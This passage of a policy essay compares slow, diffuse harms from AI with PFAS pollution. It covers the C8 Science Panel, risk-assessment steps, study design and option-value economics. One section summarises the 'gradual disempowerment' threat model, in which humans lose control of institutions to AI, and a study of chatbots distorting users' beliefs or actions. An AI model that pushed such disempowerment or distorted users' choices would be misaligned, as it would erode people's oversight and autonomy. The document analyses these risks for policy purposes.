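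Most of this harm would be delayed, because it builds up over generations of models, and it would be spread thinly across everyone who reads. A reader cannot tell that an unusual idea is missing from what they read. The harm could also last, since AI text stays on the internet after the model that wrote it is no longer used. The evidence supports several of the mechanisms, but it comes mostly from short experiments, and nobody has measured a serious loss of knowledge.

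### Gradual loss of human influence over institutions

The last candidate is a possible future harm. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control over their economies, governments and cultures even if no AI system ever seized power or deliberately disobeyed anyone.

The argument is that institutions serve people partly because people vote, buy things and protest, and partly because institutions have needed them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI takes over most of this work, institutions will have less reason to keep people healthy, educated or content. Each company or ministry that replaces people may be acting sensibly, because it would otherwise fall behind its competitors.

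Losses in one area would then make it harder to resist losses in another. If most income came from AI instead of wages, the owners of AI could spend more on lobbying, governments would depend on them for tax, and AI-written media could make the arrangement seem natural. Voters might still have the legal right to change it but have little bargaining power.

In *Two types of AI existential risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes two kinds of catastrophe. People usually imagine the "decisive" kind, in which a very powerful AI system quickly overwhelms humanity. In the "accumulative" kind, many smaller harms weaken a society until a shock it could once have survived brings it down. In her example, manipulation, insecure computer systems, surveillance, economic disruption and the loss of rights make each other worse, though none would threaten civilisation on its own.

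In Kasirzadeh's scenario, society becomes fragile and then breaks, so a government could reduce the danger by fixing the separate problems early. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, the loss could happen without a breakdown, and the economy could grow throughout. The loss would be harder to notice because the usual measures of success would all be improving.

Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, adds that regulation may shift such harms instead of removing them. For example, a company might split a high-risk product into parts that each count as low-risk, which resembles the switch from PFOA to GenX. Like the other two works, the paper presents an argument without new data.

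Oil-rich states are a rough historical test of the claim that governments neglect people they do not need. A government that lives on oil revenue depends less on taxing its citizens, and many political scientists think this makes it less democratic. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found no such general tendency when they compared countries with their own past in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Norway became rich from oil and stayed democratic, probably because its institutions were already strong. If that also holds for AI, countries with strong institutions would have a better chance of keeping control.

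There are other reasons to doubt the argument. People could own shares in AI companies, or governments could tax them and distribute the money while voters can still insist on it. AI could also help ordinary people understand policies and organise. Kulveit and colleagues reply that competition would penalise any country or company that held back to protect human influence. The main disagreement is over how strong that pressure will be, which nobody can measure yet.

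The closest thing to a measurement covers individuals rather than institutions. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, looking for cases where it might distort a person's beliefs, values or actions, for instance by writing a message to a partner that the user then sent unchanged. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations. They seemed to become more common over time, though changes in who uses Claude could explain the rise. The study measured the potential for harm in single conversations and did not follow users afterwards.

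Gradual disempowerment passes all four tests in theory, which is unsurprising because it was defined as a slow, diffuse and irreversible process. It would be the most serious of the five harms if it happened, but it has the least evidence.

### Results of the four tests

| Possible harm | Delayed? | Thinly spread? | Hard to attribute? | Lasting? | Evidence that AI causes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
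| Emotional dependence on chatbots | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Doubtful for loneliness, which eased within two weeks in Zhao and colleagues' trial | Mixed: randomised trials with null, favourable and small harmful effects |
| Loss of skill and learning | Yes for patients; within a term for students | Yes for patients | Yes for a patient; less so for a clinic or school that keeps records | Not in Pedersen and colleagues' trial; unknown for people who learn with AI from the start | Mixed: one observational study found a loss among doctors and one trial found none; tutor trials differ in sign |
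| Small biases in hiring tools | Partly: the bias acts at once, its effect on a career builds up | Yes | Yes | Plausible | Good for bias in tested models; weak for harm in real hiring |
| Narrowing of shared text and knowledge | Probably | Yes | Yes | Plausible | Moderate for the mechanisms; none for a serious loss of knowledge |
| Loss of human influence over institutions | Yes, if the argument is right | Yes, if the argument is right | Yes, if the argument is right | Yes, if the argument is right | None directly; an argument about the future |

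## How could a slow harm from AI be detected?

Most of the evidence on slow harms from AI comes from trials that lasted a few weeks or from surveys that cannot separate cause from effect. Researchers who studied PFOA in the 2000s had a harder task, because some of the people they wanted to study had been drinking it for fifty years. A lawsuit gave them the money and access they needed. Their study shows what is required to detect a slow harm after the fact, and why detection would have been much easier with advance preparation.

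### The C8 Science Panel

In November 2004 DuPont agreed to a $107 million settlement with people near its Teflon plant whose drinking water contained PFOA, also called C8 for its eight carbon atoms. Under the settlement, three epidemiologists formed the C8 Science Panel to decide whether PFOA was linked to any human disease. The two sides later agreed to pay residents who took part in a health survey, which would also give the panel data. *The C8 Health Project* (Frisbee, Brooks and colleagues, 2009) describes how the survey worked.

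An independent company ran the survey under court supervision. It set up temporary offices in the six contaminated water districts and paid each participant $150 for a questionnaire and $250 for a blood sample. Anyone who could document a year of exposure since 1950 was eligible. In 13 months, 69,030 people took part, including about 80 percent of the districts' current residents. The high turnout mattered because a survey of mainly sick or worried people could have distorted the results. Participants did not know their own exposure when they enrolled, according to *Serum Perfluorinated Compound Concentration and Attention Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder in Children*, though they knew which district they lived in.

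The typical participant had about six times as much PFOA in their blood as the typical American. But because PFOA gradually leaves the body, a blood test in 2005 could not show what someone had absorbed in 1975. Shin, Vieira and colleagues (2011), in *Retrospective Exposure Estimation and Predicted versus Observed Serum Perfluorooctanoic Acid Concentrations*, therefore reconstructed people's exposure year by year, back to 1951:

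1. They used estimates of the plant's emissions to model how much PFOA had reached the air, the river, the groundwater and the public wells each year.
2. They matched each person's past addresses to maps of the water pipes, and estimated how much tap water the person drank at home and at work.
3. They converted each year's intake into a blood level with a build-up model like the one toxicologists use for PFAS generally.
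4. They compared the predicted levels for 2005–2006 with the measured ones.

Across 45,276 people, the model predicted a median blood level of 14.2 parts per billion, while the measured median was 24.3. The predicted and measured rankings had a correlation of 0.67, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation was 0.82 among people who had not changed home or workplace for five years and had reported how much water they drank. The model put most people's levels too low but ranked them fairly well, and comparing high and low exposure depends on the ranking. Such reconstructions are still easy to get wrong. In *Erratum*, Shin, Vieira and colleagues (2013) reported that the water concentrations they had used for four of the six districts did not match their earlier estimates.

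The panel also needed reliable diagnoses. *Design, Methods, and Population for a Study of PFOA Health Effects* (Winquist, Lally and colleagues, 2013) describes how researchers interviewed 32,254 residents and plant workers between 2008 and 2011 and checked many of the illnesses they reported against medical records or cancer registries. Among the cases they checked, the researchers confirmed 92 percent of the cancers but only 36 percent of the cases of ulcerative colitis, an inflammation of the bowel.

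The settlement defined a "probable link" as a connection between PFOA and a disease among the residents that was more likely than not. This is the usual standard of proof in civil courts, and it is lower than the one most scientists apply before calling something a cause. In 2011 and 2012 the panel found probable links with six conditions: high cholesterol, ulcerative colitis, thyroid disease, testicular cancer, kidney cancer and high blood pressure in pregnancy. According to HPCBD's *The C8 Science Panel*, a page by the residents' lawyers, DuPont could then no longer deny in these residents' trials that PFOA can cause the six conditions. For other diseases, the evidence fell short of "more likely than not", but a weaker link could still exist, so the lawyers go too far when they write that the panel ruled those diseases out.

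Boston, Keck and colleagues (2025), in *The evolution of PFAS epidemiology*, dispute two of the six findings, arguing that later research does not support the links with kidney cancer and thyroid disease. They work for Roux, a consultancy, and their review is not systematic. They also tend to treat results that are not statistically significant as signs of no effect. One analysis they cite pooled several studies and estimated a 23 percent increase in kidney cancer, with a confidence interval from a 1 percent decrease to a 51 percent increase, which leaves the question open. Their better evidence is a study that tried to repeat an earlier positive finding in a larger, more diverse group and found no association. But its participants did not come from a heavily contaminated area, so it cannot rule out harm at the levels found near the plant.

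The C8 study worked because DuPont paid for it but could not control it, since both sides had chosen the panel and a court supervised the survey. The researchers also had usable records of emissions, water supplies and addresses. Exposure varied widely, which partly made up for the lack of unexposed people. Winquist and colleagues cite a median of 354 parts per billion among residents tested in Little Hocking, Ohio, compared with 4 in the country as a whole.

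Few contaminated communities have all of these advantages. This study happened because a family's cattle died, and the panel reported about sixty years after the plant began using PFOA. A large AI company has the money for such a study and could have much better exposure records than DuPont had, because its servers can log each conversation. But the company usually controls those records, and no court has appointed a panel to study them.

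### The four steps of the Red Book

American regulators have a standard way to organise this kind of research. In the 1970s, as Bogen recounts in Elicitation, federal agencies reached wildly different estimates of risk from the same studies because they made different assumptions. Congress asked for advice, and the result was the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), which people call the Red Book. It divides the assessment of a risk into four steps:

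- Hazard identification: can the substance cause the harm at all?
- Dose–response assessment: how does the likelihood or size of the harm change with the dose?
- Exposure assessment: how many people are exposed, and to how much?
- Risk characterisation: given the first three answers, how much harm should we expect in the population, and how uncertain is that estimate?

A 2009 review by the National Academies recommended that the EPA keep this framework.

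The committee also wanted agencies to distinguish between assessing a risk and deciding how to manage it. The EPA's 2022 advisory level for PFOA in drinking water was an estimate of what is safe, while the binding 2024 limit was a decision that also depended on what is feasible. Bogen warns that if an agency mixes the two, officials may adjust the science to suit a policy or present a political choice as if science had settled it.

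The committee considered having scientists and decision-makers work in separate organisations and rejected the idea, although people sometimes think it recommended this. It thought the two groups needed to talk to each other, and that the main problem was a shortage of data, which reorganising would not fix. It asked instead for written assessments that explain each assumption, and for independent scientists to review the important ones.

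The distinction would be useful for AI. A company that says only that its product is safe is making two claims at once. The first is an estimate of the harm, such as "about one in a thousand users becomes dependent on this chatbot", which other researchers can check. The second is that this rate is low enough to release the product, which is a judgement about other people's welfare that no experiment can show to be correct.

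### Trying the steps on a chatbot

A regulator that wanted to assess emotional dependence on chatbots in this way would have trouble with the first step, because researchers do not agree on what the harm is. Some measure loneliness, others measure time spent with friends or distress when a conversation ends, and the results can differ. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, friendlier chatbots made people sadder about saying goodbye but had no detectable effect on their emotional health. *The jingle jangle fallacy in digital well-being research is hindering scientific progress* (Montag and Elhai, 2026) describes the same confusion across research on digital technology, where researchers can use one term for different things or different terms for the same thing.

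There is also little research on long-term effects. *How Users Perceive and Respond to Digital Humans*, a review of 51 studies of human-like AI and virtual characters, found that many examined a single encounter. Thirty-four of the studies were about marketing and similar consumer settings, and far fewer were about long-term companionship.

The second step is the hardest, because nobody knows what counts as a dose. A microgram of PFOA is the same substance whoever swallows it, and a blood test measures what a person has absorbed from all sources combined. An hour with a chatbot can involve very different kinds of use. One student might spend an hour a day on homework with it, while another spends ten minutes every night telling it things that nobody else knows. Measured in minutes, the first student has six times the dose. If confiding, rather than time spent, creates dependence, researchers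 who count minutes would put the second student in the low-exposure group and might conclude that heavier use protects people.

Researchers could instead count messages, personal disclosures or months since the first conversation, but existing results do not clearly show which to use. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, the age of a person's account seemed to matter, while daily minutes did not. Many studies also rely on people's own reports of how much they use a device, which are often inaccurate. *The Technologically Mediated Motherhood Constellation* makes this point about parents and technology, and adds that grouping different uses together can hide important distinctions. Screen time, for example, includes both reading bad news at night and taking part in a moderated support group.

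AI products also keep changing. In *Digital Mental Health Research Priorities, Revisited*, the editors advise that research on AI models no longer in use is generally of historical interest. Applying that advice to slow harms would be a mistake, though it is sensible for someone choosing a therapy app today. If an effect takes five years to appear, the model that caused it will probably be out of use by then. Similarly, researchers studied PFOA most intensively after its American manufacturers had begun to phase it out.

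A partial solution is to vary one feature of a chatbot at random, as Kirk and colleagues did with friendliness. This gives a clear dose of that feature, though not of chatbot use in general. Researchers studying usage records could also choose several measures of dose in advance and report the results for all of them.

The third step, exposure assessment, should be easier because companies have logs. But many people use more than one chatbot, and no single company has logs of their total use. That leaves little evidence for risk characterisation. If ten million people confide in a chatbot every day, it could make 10,000 of them dependent at a rate of one in a thousand, or 500,000 at a rate of one in twenty. A regulator cannot tell which figure is closer to the truth from month-long trials that define dependence in different ways.

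### How default assumptions decide results

When assessors lack data, they have to make assumptions, which can affect their estimates more than the data do. Suppose we know only that 100 units of a substance harm one person in a thousand, and that ten million people are exposed to 1 unit each. We should expect 100 cases if risk is proportional to dose at every dose, but none if the substance is harmless below a threshold of 10 units.

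Bogen's main example is radiation. Regulators have long assumed that any dose carries some risk, and in 2021 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected petitions to drop that assumption. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to reconsider it and to adopt fixed limits within 18 months, as part of a plan to build more nuclear power. Bogen notes that the order cited no new evidence. Changing the default assumption would lower estimates of risk even if the evidence stayed the same.

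A default can also err towards caution. The Delaney Clause of 1958 barred American regulators from approving any food additive that caused cancer in people or animals, at any dose. When the Food and Drug Administration applied it to artificial sweeteners, critics complained that the rats in the studies had received unrealistic amounts. Their objection was reasonable for the sweeteners, but if the law had required evidence of harm at ordinary doses, regulators might have had to wait decades to act.

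Bogen's third example concerns who makes the assumptions. The EPA's deputy administrator told staff to stop using IRIS, the central programme for assessing chemicals, and to let the agency's policy offices do the assessments. This weakens the separation that the Red Book recommended, even if every official involved acts in good faith.

A chatbot company could make a similar choice without anyone noticing. If it assumed that less than an hour of use a day was harmless, it would look for harm only among its heaviest users. Assuming that every extra minute adds the same risk is no more neutral, and the dose–response relation found in the trial by Kirk and colleagues fit neither assumption. Until there is better evidence, an assessment should show how much its conclusion changes under each plausible assumption.

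### Why the comparison group has to come first

Imagine that a form of depression affects 2.0 percent of people each year, and that regular use of some AI product raises this to 2.2 percent. Among 100 million users, that would be 200,000 extra cases a year, but a doctor with 50 such patients a year would see only about five more. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5 percent significance level, a researcher needs n people in each group, where

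n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

With p₁ = 0.020 and p₂ = 0.022, n is about 81,000. This assumes nobody in the comparison group uses the product. If some do, that group's rate goes up and the difference between the groups shrinks.

| Share of comparison group actually exposed | Rate in comparison group | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00% | 81,000 |
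| 50% | 2.10% | 330,000 |
| 75% | 2.15% | 1.3 million |
| 90% | 2.18% | 8.4 million |

At 90 percent, the difference is a tenth of its original size, and the study must be about a hundred times as large because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the difference. The harm to users is the same in every row. The same problem arose with the Red Cross blood that 3M's laboratory used for comparison, so researchers need to arrange a comparison group before a product becomes widespread.

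A company could stagger a release, picking at random which users, schools or regions get a new feature first, and compare them with those still waiting. A company with tens of millions of users could easily find two groups of 81,000. If it assigned whole schools or regions instead of individuals, it would need more people, because those in the same place tend to resemble each other.

Staggering a feature's release by six months cannot reveal a harm that takes five years to appear, and few companies would keep a feature from some customers for that long. People in the waiting group may also use a competitor's product, which brings back the problem in the table. No trial of this kind can detect a harm to something everyone shares, such as the variety of published writing.

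To detect slower harms, researchers need baseline measurements taken before most people were exposed, or from people who have not yet been exposed. Schools could keep samples of essays that pupils wrote without AI, and clinics could record how often doctors find adenomas without AI. Companies could archive old models so that researchers can test them later. In the C8 survey, a second laboratory's results showed that the first laboratory's readings were about 30 percent too high. Because the project had kept frozen blood, it was able to retest roughly 25,000 samples.

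Detection also depends on what researchers measure. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that they list possible harms in advance, including loss of skill and over-reliance, and report all of them, not just the statistically significant ones. It notes that some harms may appear only after long use or once the tool is taken away, so a trial that stops measuring on the last day of use could miss them. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) adds that researchers often pick outcomes because a platform already records them. Time spent in an app, for example, is easy to record, but it could rise because people enjoy the app or because they cannot stop.

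### Getting evidence sooner

The C8 panel took about seven years after the settlement to report. An AI product can change completely in that time. *Fixing the science of digital technology harms* (Orben and Matias, *Science*, 2025) argues that research on digital technology is caught in a cycle. Companies leave safety research to university scientists who lack the money and data to do it quickly. Governments then lack the evidence to regulate, so companies have little reason to pay for better research.

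According to a University of Cambridge account, they propose a public registry where people can report harms, like the registries for polluted waterways or car crashes. They also propose testing remedies while researchers are still establishing the harm. For instance, a company could show half its users reminders to take breaks before anyone has proved that long sessions hurt them. If those users do better than the other half, that is also evidence about the cause.

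They also propose "minimum viable evidence", a lower standard of proof for starting such tests. Panels of experts or members of the public would set it, and it would fall further if a company obstructed outside research or hid its own safety tests. This is the most useful of their ideas for a case like PFAS, where 3M gained decades of sales by not naming the chemical in Guy and Taves's samples. Under this rule, withholding information would make intervention more likely. The harm from a mistake would also be modest, because the lower standard would justify a trial of a remedy, not a ban.

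A registry would be less useful for slow harms. It works best when an effect is unusual and its cause is obvious, as with Tennant's cattle. A person whose risk of depression has gone from 2.0 to 2.2 percent has nothing to report. Consumer Reports' *Bad If True*, an article about Matias's work, points out that some people are harmed by things they cannot see, such as being charged more than other customers. A registry also cannot give the rate of harm, because it does not count people who were exposed but not harmed. Its reports are better used as leads for a proper study.

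Faster research could also mean more bad research. In *From social media to artificial intelligence*, Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should fix the persistent faults in studies of young people and social media before repeating them with AI.

### What outside researchers can see

Almost every way to detect a slow harm from AI depends on data that AI companies hold. Some companies publish their own analyses, such as Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations, or work with academics, as OpenAI did with MIT. These studies draw on real use, but outsiders can do them only if the company agrees.

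Researchers can also use public collections of conversations, such as *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng and colleagues, 2023), which contains a million, mostly from a website where people could try different language models. Researchers can see what people typed, but cannot follow the users to see how they fared. A more promising method is to ask volunteers to download their chat histories and answer surveys about their health. This connects use with outcomes and needs nothing from the company except an export button. However, volunteers may differ from other users, and they may leave out the conversations that matter most.

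European law gives researchers stronger rights to social media data. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) discusses Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets approved researchers request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines to study risks to society. The article covers a chatbot only if the European Commission designates it as one of these services, so the law does not create a general right to AI usage data. Even with full access to logs of what people did with a chatbot, a researcher would still need to know who became ill, lost a skill or failed to find a job.

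### False alarms and privacy

Anyone who looks for many harms at once will find some that are not real. If researchers test 50 possible effects of a harmless product at the 5 percent level, they should expect two or three statistically significant results. The C8 Science Panel acknowledged that some of the many diseases it studied might appear linked to PFOA by chance.

Researchers can reduce false alarms by naming a few main outcomes in advance and checking any unexpected result in a new group of people. They can also use a stricter significance level. At 0.1 percent instead of 5 percent, 50 tests of a harmless product would produce at least one false alarm about one time in twenty. The depression study would then need about 176,000 people in each group instead of 81,000. A large company could manage a study of that size, but most universities could not.

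Larger samples do not correct for bias, though. If lonely people talk to chatbots more, a survey of ten million users will show a precise link between chatbots and loneliness whether or not chatbots cause loneliness. Random assignment deals with this bias, which is another reason to prefer staggered releases to surveys. A failure to repeat a result also does not always mean that the result was false. The 2026 review *PFAS* notes that findings from different contaminated populations often disagree. People in Ronneby had mostly absorbed PFOS and PFHxS, while those near the DuPont plant had absorbed PFOA. Two chatbots could differ at least as much, so studies of them could disagree without either being wrong.

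PFAS show the danger of monitoring only for harms that experts already expect, even though doing so would avoid most false alarms. Bowles (2022), in *Examining the utility of existing chemical hazard paradigms*, explains that chemists used to predict whether a substance would build up in animals by measuring how readily it dissolves in a fatty liquid. PFOS and PFOA build up by attaching to proteins instead, so the standard test measured the wrong property. Some broad monitoring of AI is therefore worthwhile despite its false alarms, as long as nobody treats a first result as proof.

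The privacy objection is more serious, because people tell chatbots things they would not tell a doctor. Some residents near the DuPont plant also feared that they could lose their insurance or their jobs because of the survey. The organisers hired a separate company to build a secure data system and asked participants for permission before sharing their records with the panel. An independent body could hold AI data on similar terms and release only totals for large groups.

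A staggered release also lets researchers look for harm without reading any conversations. They need to know who received the feature, when they received it and how those people are doing. To work out what counts as a dose, they would need some information about content, which they could get from people who agree to share it. About a quarter of the adults in the C8 survey did not consent to share their information with the panel, but the panel still had some 40,000 people to approach for its follow-up study.

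## When is it right to act before the evidence is complete?

Good evidence about a slow harm can take ten years or more to collect, and companies go on selling the product in the meantime. A government that waits may let the harm become permanent, but one that acts at once may needlessly deprive people of something useful. Economists have studied this choice since the 1970s, at first for decisions about whether to develop land. Their answer depends mainly on whether the harm is reversible and whether people learn about it by waiting or only by using the product.

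### Option value

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers whether to develop wild land when development is permanent and its future costs are uncertain. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) studies a similar choice about a planned ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. Both papers find that planners who treat the average expected outcome as certain will choose the permanent option too often, even if they are not averse to risk. Their calculation leaves out the value of keeping a choice open until more is known, which economists call option value.

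As an example with invented figures, suppose a product gives people a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. There is a 30 percent chance that it also causes a loss of 50, which nobody can undo once the product is in use. If everyone starts using it now, the expected value is 10 + 10 − 0.3 × 50 = 5. This is positive, so a planner who looks only at averages will go ahead.

Now suppose the planner keeps the product off the market for the first period while researchers find out whether it is harmful. There is a 70 percent chance that it is safe and people can enjoy it in the second period, so waiting has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7. Waiting is better than starting, even though it gives up the first period's benefits. The table adds three more cases.

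| Can the loss be undone? | How do people learn the truth? | Choice | Sum | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Either way | Full use now | 10 + 10 − 0.3 × 50 | 5 |
| No | Research while waiting | Wait one period | 0.7 × 10 | 7 |
| Yes, by stopping after one period | By the end of the first period | Full use now | 10 + 0.7 × 10 | 17 |
| No | Only through use | Wait one period | No use in either period | 0 |
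| No | Only through use | 10% trial, then decide | 1 + 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 | 6.8 |

If people can stop in time to avoid the loss, the planner has no reason to wait. The planner can collect 10 now, learn whether the product is safe, and continue only if it is. If people can learn about the product's safety only by using it, waiting teaches the planner nothing. Starting in the second period would still be worth 10 − 15 = −5, so a planner who waited would never start.

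A small trial does much better. It brings a benefit of 1 in the first period and an expected loss of 1.5. If the product is safe, everyone gets it in the second period. If it is harmful, the people in the trial have already suffered the loss, so they may as well keep using it in the second period for another benefit of 1. The total of 6.8 is almost as good as waiting for free research.

*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) defines option value as the difference between waiting with new information and waiting without it. In the example this is 7 − 0 = 7. The advantage of waiting over starting is a different quantity, 7 − 5 = 2. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) notes that option value is never negative, but that starting at once can still be the better choice. If the chance of harm were 20 percent instead of 30, full use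 now would be worth 10 and waiting would be worth 8. The two are equal at 25 percent. So the permanence of a harm strengthens the case for delay but doesn't settle it.

The example also assumes that the research works. If researchers had only an even chance of detecting the harm, waiting would be worth 1, because the planner would sometimes approve a harmful product. The chance of detection would have to be at least five in six for waiting to beat full use. A ban without a research programme therefore has little option value, because the public gives up the product's benefits without learning whether it is harmful.

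Fisher and Hanemann thought that people could usually learn about environmental harm without causing it. Biologists can study the plants in a forest without cutting it down, for example, whereas an oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil under the sea. They wrote that when only use provides information, the right policy depends on how much use it takes. The trial in the table is worth 6.8 only because a tenth of the users is enough to reveal the truth. If the trial had just a one in ten chance of revealing the harm, it would be worth 0.5, and full use now would be better. Trials are less likely to reveal slow harms, because they may end before the harms appear.

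Economists have also found exceptions to the general argument. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that it holds more widely than many had thought, but can fail when people strongly prefer to keep their consumption steady over time.

### Persistence as a sufficient reason

Chemists could tell from the structure of PFAS that they would last, long before anyone knew whether they were harmful. People therefore knew early on that any harm would be permanent, but not how likely it was. Cousins, DeWitt and colleagues (2020) argue that this persistence is reason enough for governments to phase out all non-essential uses of PFAS, without waiting for evidence that each one is toxic.

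One argument for acting early is that persistent chemicals accumulate. If factories release 100 tonnes a year of a chemical with a half-life of one year, the amount in the environment levels off at about 144 tonnes. If the chemical never breaks down, there are 5,000 tonnes after fifty years and the total keeps rising. Exposure rises with it, and so does the chance of an effect, including effects nobody has thought to test for. *Outside the Safe Operating Space of a New Planetary Boundary* calls persistence the key factor that lets pollution problems "spiral out of control".

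Some critics reply that sand and rocks are persistent too. Cousins and colleagues answer that PFAS are synthetic, that companies keep adding to them and that living things can often absorb them. They accept that some PFAS are of low health concern and that a few rare ones break down, but they doubt that testing can identify the dangerous ones in time. When they wrote, the EPA had listed more than 8,000 PFAS and was running laboratory tests on 150.

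They go too far when they call a harmful effect "ultimately inevitable" if emissions continue. More exposure to a substance causes harm only if the substance is harmful at a dose that people or wildlife can reach. But a weaker claim would be enough to support their policy. If the benefit in the example were 3 per period instead of 10, full use would be worth 6 − 15 = −9, and there would be no case for starting. If the benefit were 40, full use would be worth 65, compared with only 28 for waiting. Ski wax is probably like the first case and some medical uses like the second, which is a good reason to treat essential uses differently.

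The difficulty is deciding which uses are essential. Hansen and colleagues warn that PFAS may be hard to replace in many uses without changing how a product performs or doing a lot of research. Grandjean's milder proposal is that companies test PFAS substitutes and other persistent chemicals before selling them widely. This costs less if a chemical turns out to be harmless, but it relies on tests that can miss slow effects.

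### What PFAS pollution costs now

Recent estimates of the cost of cleaning up PFAS across Europe give some idea of the lasting loss. According to the Royal Society of Chemistry's article *€200bn-a-year PFAS clean-up effort*, Alison Ling and colleagues calculated that dealing with the older pollution would cost €1.1 billion to €6 billion a year if all emissions stopped. If emissions continue, the cost rises to between €52 billion and €200 billion a year, and even that spending would remove less than 2 percent of what factories and products currently release.

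The higher estimate includes newer, smaller PFAS such as trifluoroacetic acid, which are much harder to remove from water, so delay doesn't explain the whole gap between these estimates. Still, the study shows that cleaning up PFAS can't substitute for releasing less of them.

The European Commission published a separate study in January 2026. Food Packaging Forum's *Environmental remediation of PFAS could cost €1.5 trillion says European Commission report* summarises its four scenarios, which cover health costs and the treatment of soil and water. Continuing as now would cost about €440 billion. Ending the pollution at its source by 2040 would reduce that by €110 billion to €330 billion, the figure in The Standard's *'Forever chemicals' could cost Europe up to 1.7 trillion euros by 2050*. Cleaning surface water and groundwater to EU standards would cost almost €1.5 trillion.

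On these figures, Europe would still pay three quarters of the cost even if it stopped using PFAS, because the harm is largely irreversible. The study covers only four PFAS, so the true cost is probably higher. But it counts only the costs of pollution, and a full comparison would also include the cost of doing without PFAS.

American companies have paid large settlements as well. CHEM Trust (2025), a charity that campaigns against harmful chemicals, told a British parliamentary inquiry that 3M's settlement with water suppliers could reach $12.5 billion, and that DuPont, Chemours and Corteva had settled similar claims for $1.19 billion. In June 2026 Chemours reached a settlement worth about $450 million, the first to resolve federal enforcement claims against a PFAS manufacturer. The penalty itself is $22.5 million (Daly, 2026). Most of the rest will pay for clean drinking water and pollution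 controls, and Chemours can continue to make PFAS.

These sums show that early safeguards could have been worth a great deal. They don't prove that a planner in 1950 should have banned PFAS, because the planner would not have known that these chemicals, out of all the new ones, would prove so harmful. But the planner could have known that PFAS would persist in the environment, and testing a handful of persistent chemicals in the 1950s would have cost a tiny fraction of €440 billion.

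### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology early on, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it has become part of the economy, and changing it is slow and expensive. PFAS fit this description. In 1950, DuPont and 3M could have chosen other products at little cost, but by 2000 PFAS were in fire stations, factories and water supplies across the world.

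Collingridge recommended choosing technologies whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct at little expense. He didn't think better forecasting would solve the problem. In the worked example, making the loss avoidable raises the best available value from 7 to 17, so a way to stop in time would be worth up to 10. For AI, this might mean that a hospital makes sure some doctors stay practiced at working without the software, or that a government office keeps the records and staff it would need to go back to working without AI. Such measures are useful even if nobody can predict which harm will occur.

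The dilemma describes a tendency, with exceptions in both directions. The persistence of PFAS was visible early, and governments eventually removed lead from petrol after decades of use. We can't infer from the dilemma whether the effects of AI are as hard to undo as those of PFAS, because that is a factual question.

### Why economic models of AI disagree

Economists have applied this reasoning to AI and reached different conclusions. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one. The technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, in which case some sectors will be unable to switch back. Their example is secondary schools, where it may be impossible to remove chatbots even if it becomes clear that chatbots harm learning.

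In their model, every year without a disaster is reassuring. If the initial chance that the technology is dangerous is μ₀, and a dangerous technology causes a disaster at a rate λ per year, the chance after t uneventful years is

μ(t) = μ₀e^(−λt) / (μ₀e^(−λt) + 1 − μ₀).

One model of how fast to adopt a risky new technology starts with a 20 percent chance that the technology is dangerous. If it is, a disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance of danger falls to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent. The best policy in the model is to adopt the technology first in the sectors where damage would be smallest, then speed up as confidence in its safety grows. In a numerical example where the new technology grows at 2.6 percent a year and the old one at 2 percent, full adoption takes about 40 years.

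If the new technology grows at 3.8 percent, adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster growth justifies slower adoption only when the possible damage is large, and there are two reasons for this result. The first is the assumption that a more capable technology does proportionally more damage. The second is that faster growth makes distant benefits larger relative to present ones, so a few years' delay matters less. If the possible damage is small compared with the benefits, faster growth is a reason to adopt more quickly.

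In the model, companies also adopt the technology too fast because they count the damage to themselves but not all the damage to other people. Acemoglu and Lensman show that governments could correct this with a different tax for each sector, or partly correct it by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that people learn about the danger as time passes, however little they use the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, where the chance of discovering a harm depends on how many people use the technology. The table shows how the prospect of learning changes the best rate of early adoption. In the table, an optimist would adopt AI without further information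 and a pessimist would not.

| How people learn | Adoption can be reversed | Adoption cannot be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Faster | Slower for an optimist; faster for a moderate pessimist |
| In the lab | No change | Slower for an optimist; no change for a pessimist |

Acemoglu and Lensman disagree with Gans mostly about how people discover harms. Acemoglu and Lensman argue that experts can recognise many misuses of AI before the technology is widespread. Gans replies that laboratory studies can detect direct effects, but not what happens when everyone adapts to a technology. A trial can show that one student learns less with a chatbot, but not how schools will set exams once every student has one. Both are right about some harms. The trials of companion chatbots are a kind of laboratory study, while the narrowing of published writing shows up only when many people use similar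 tools.

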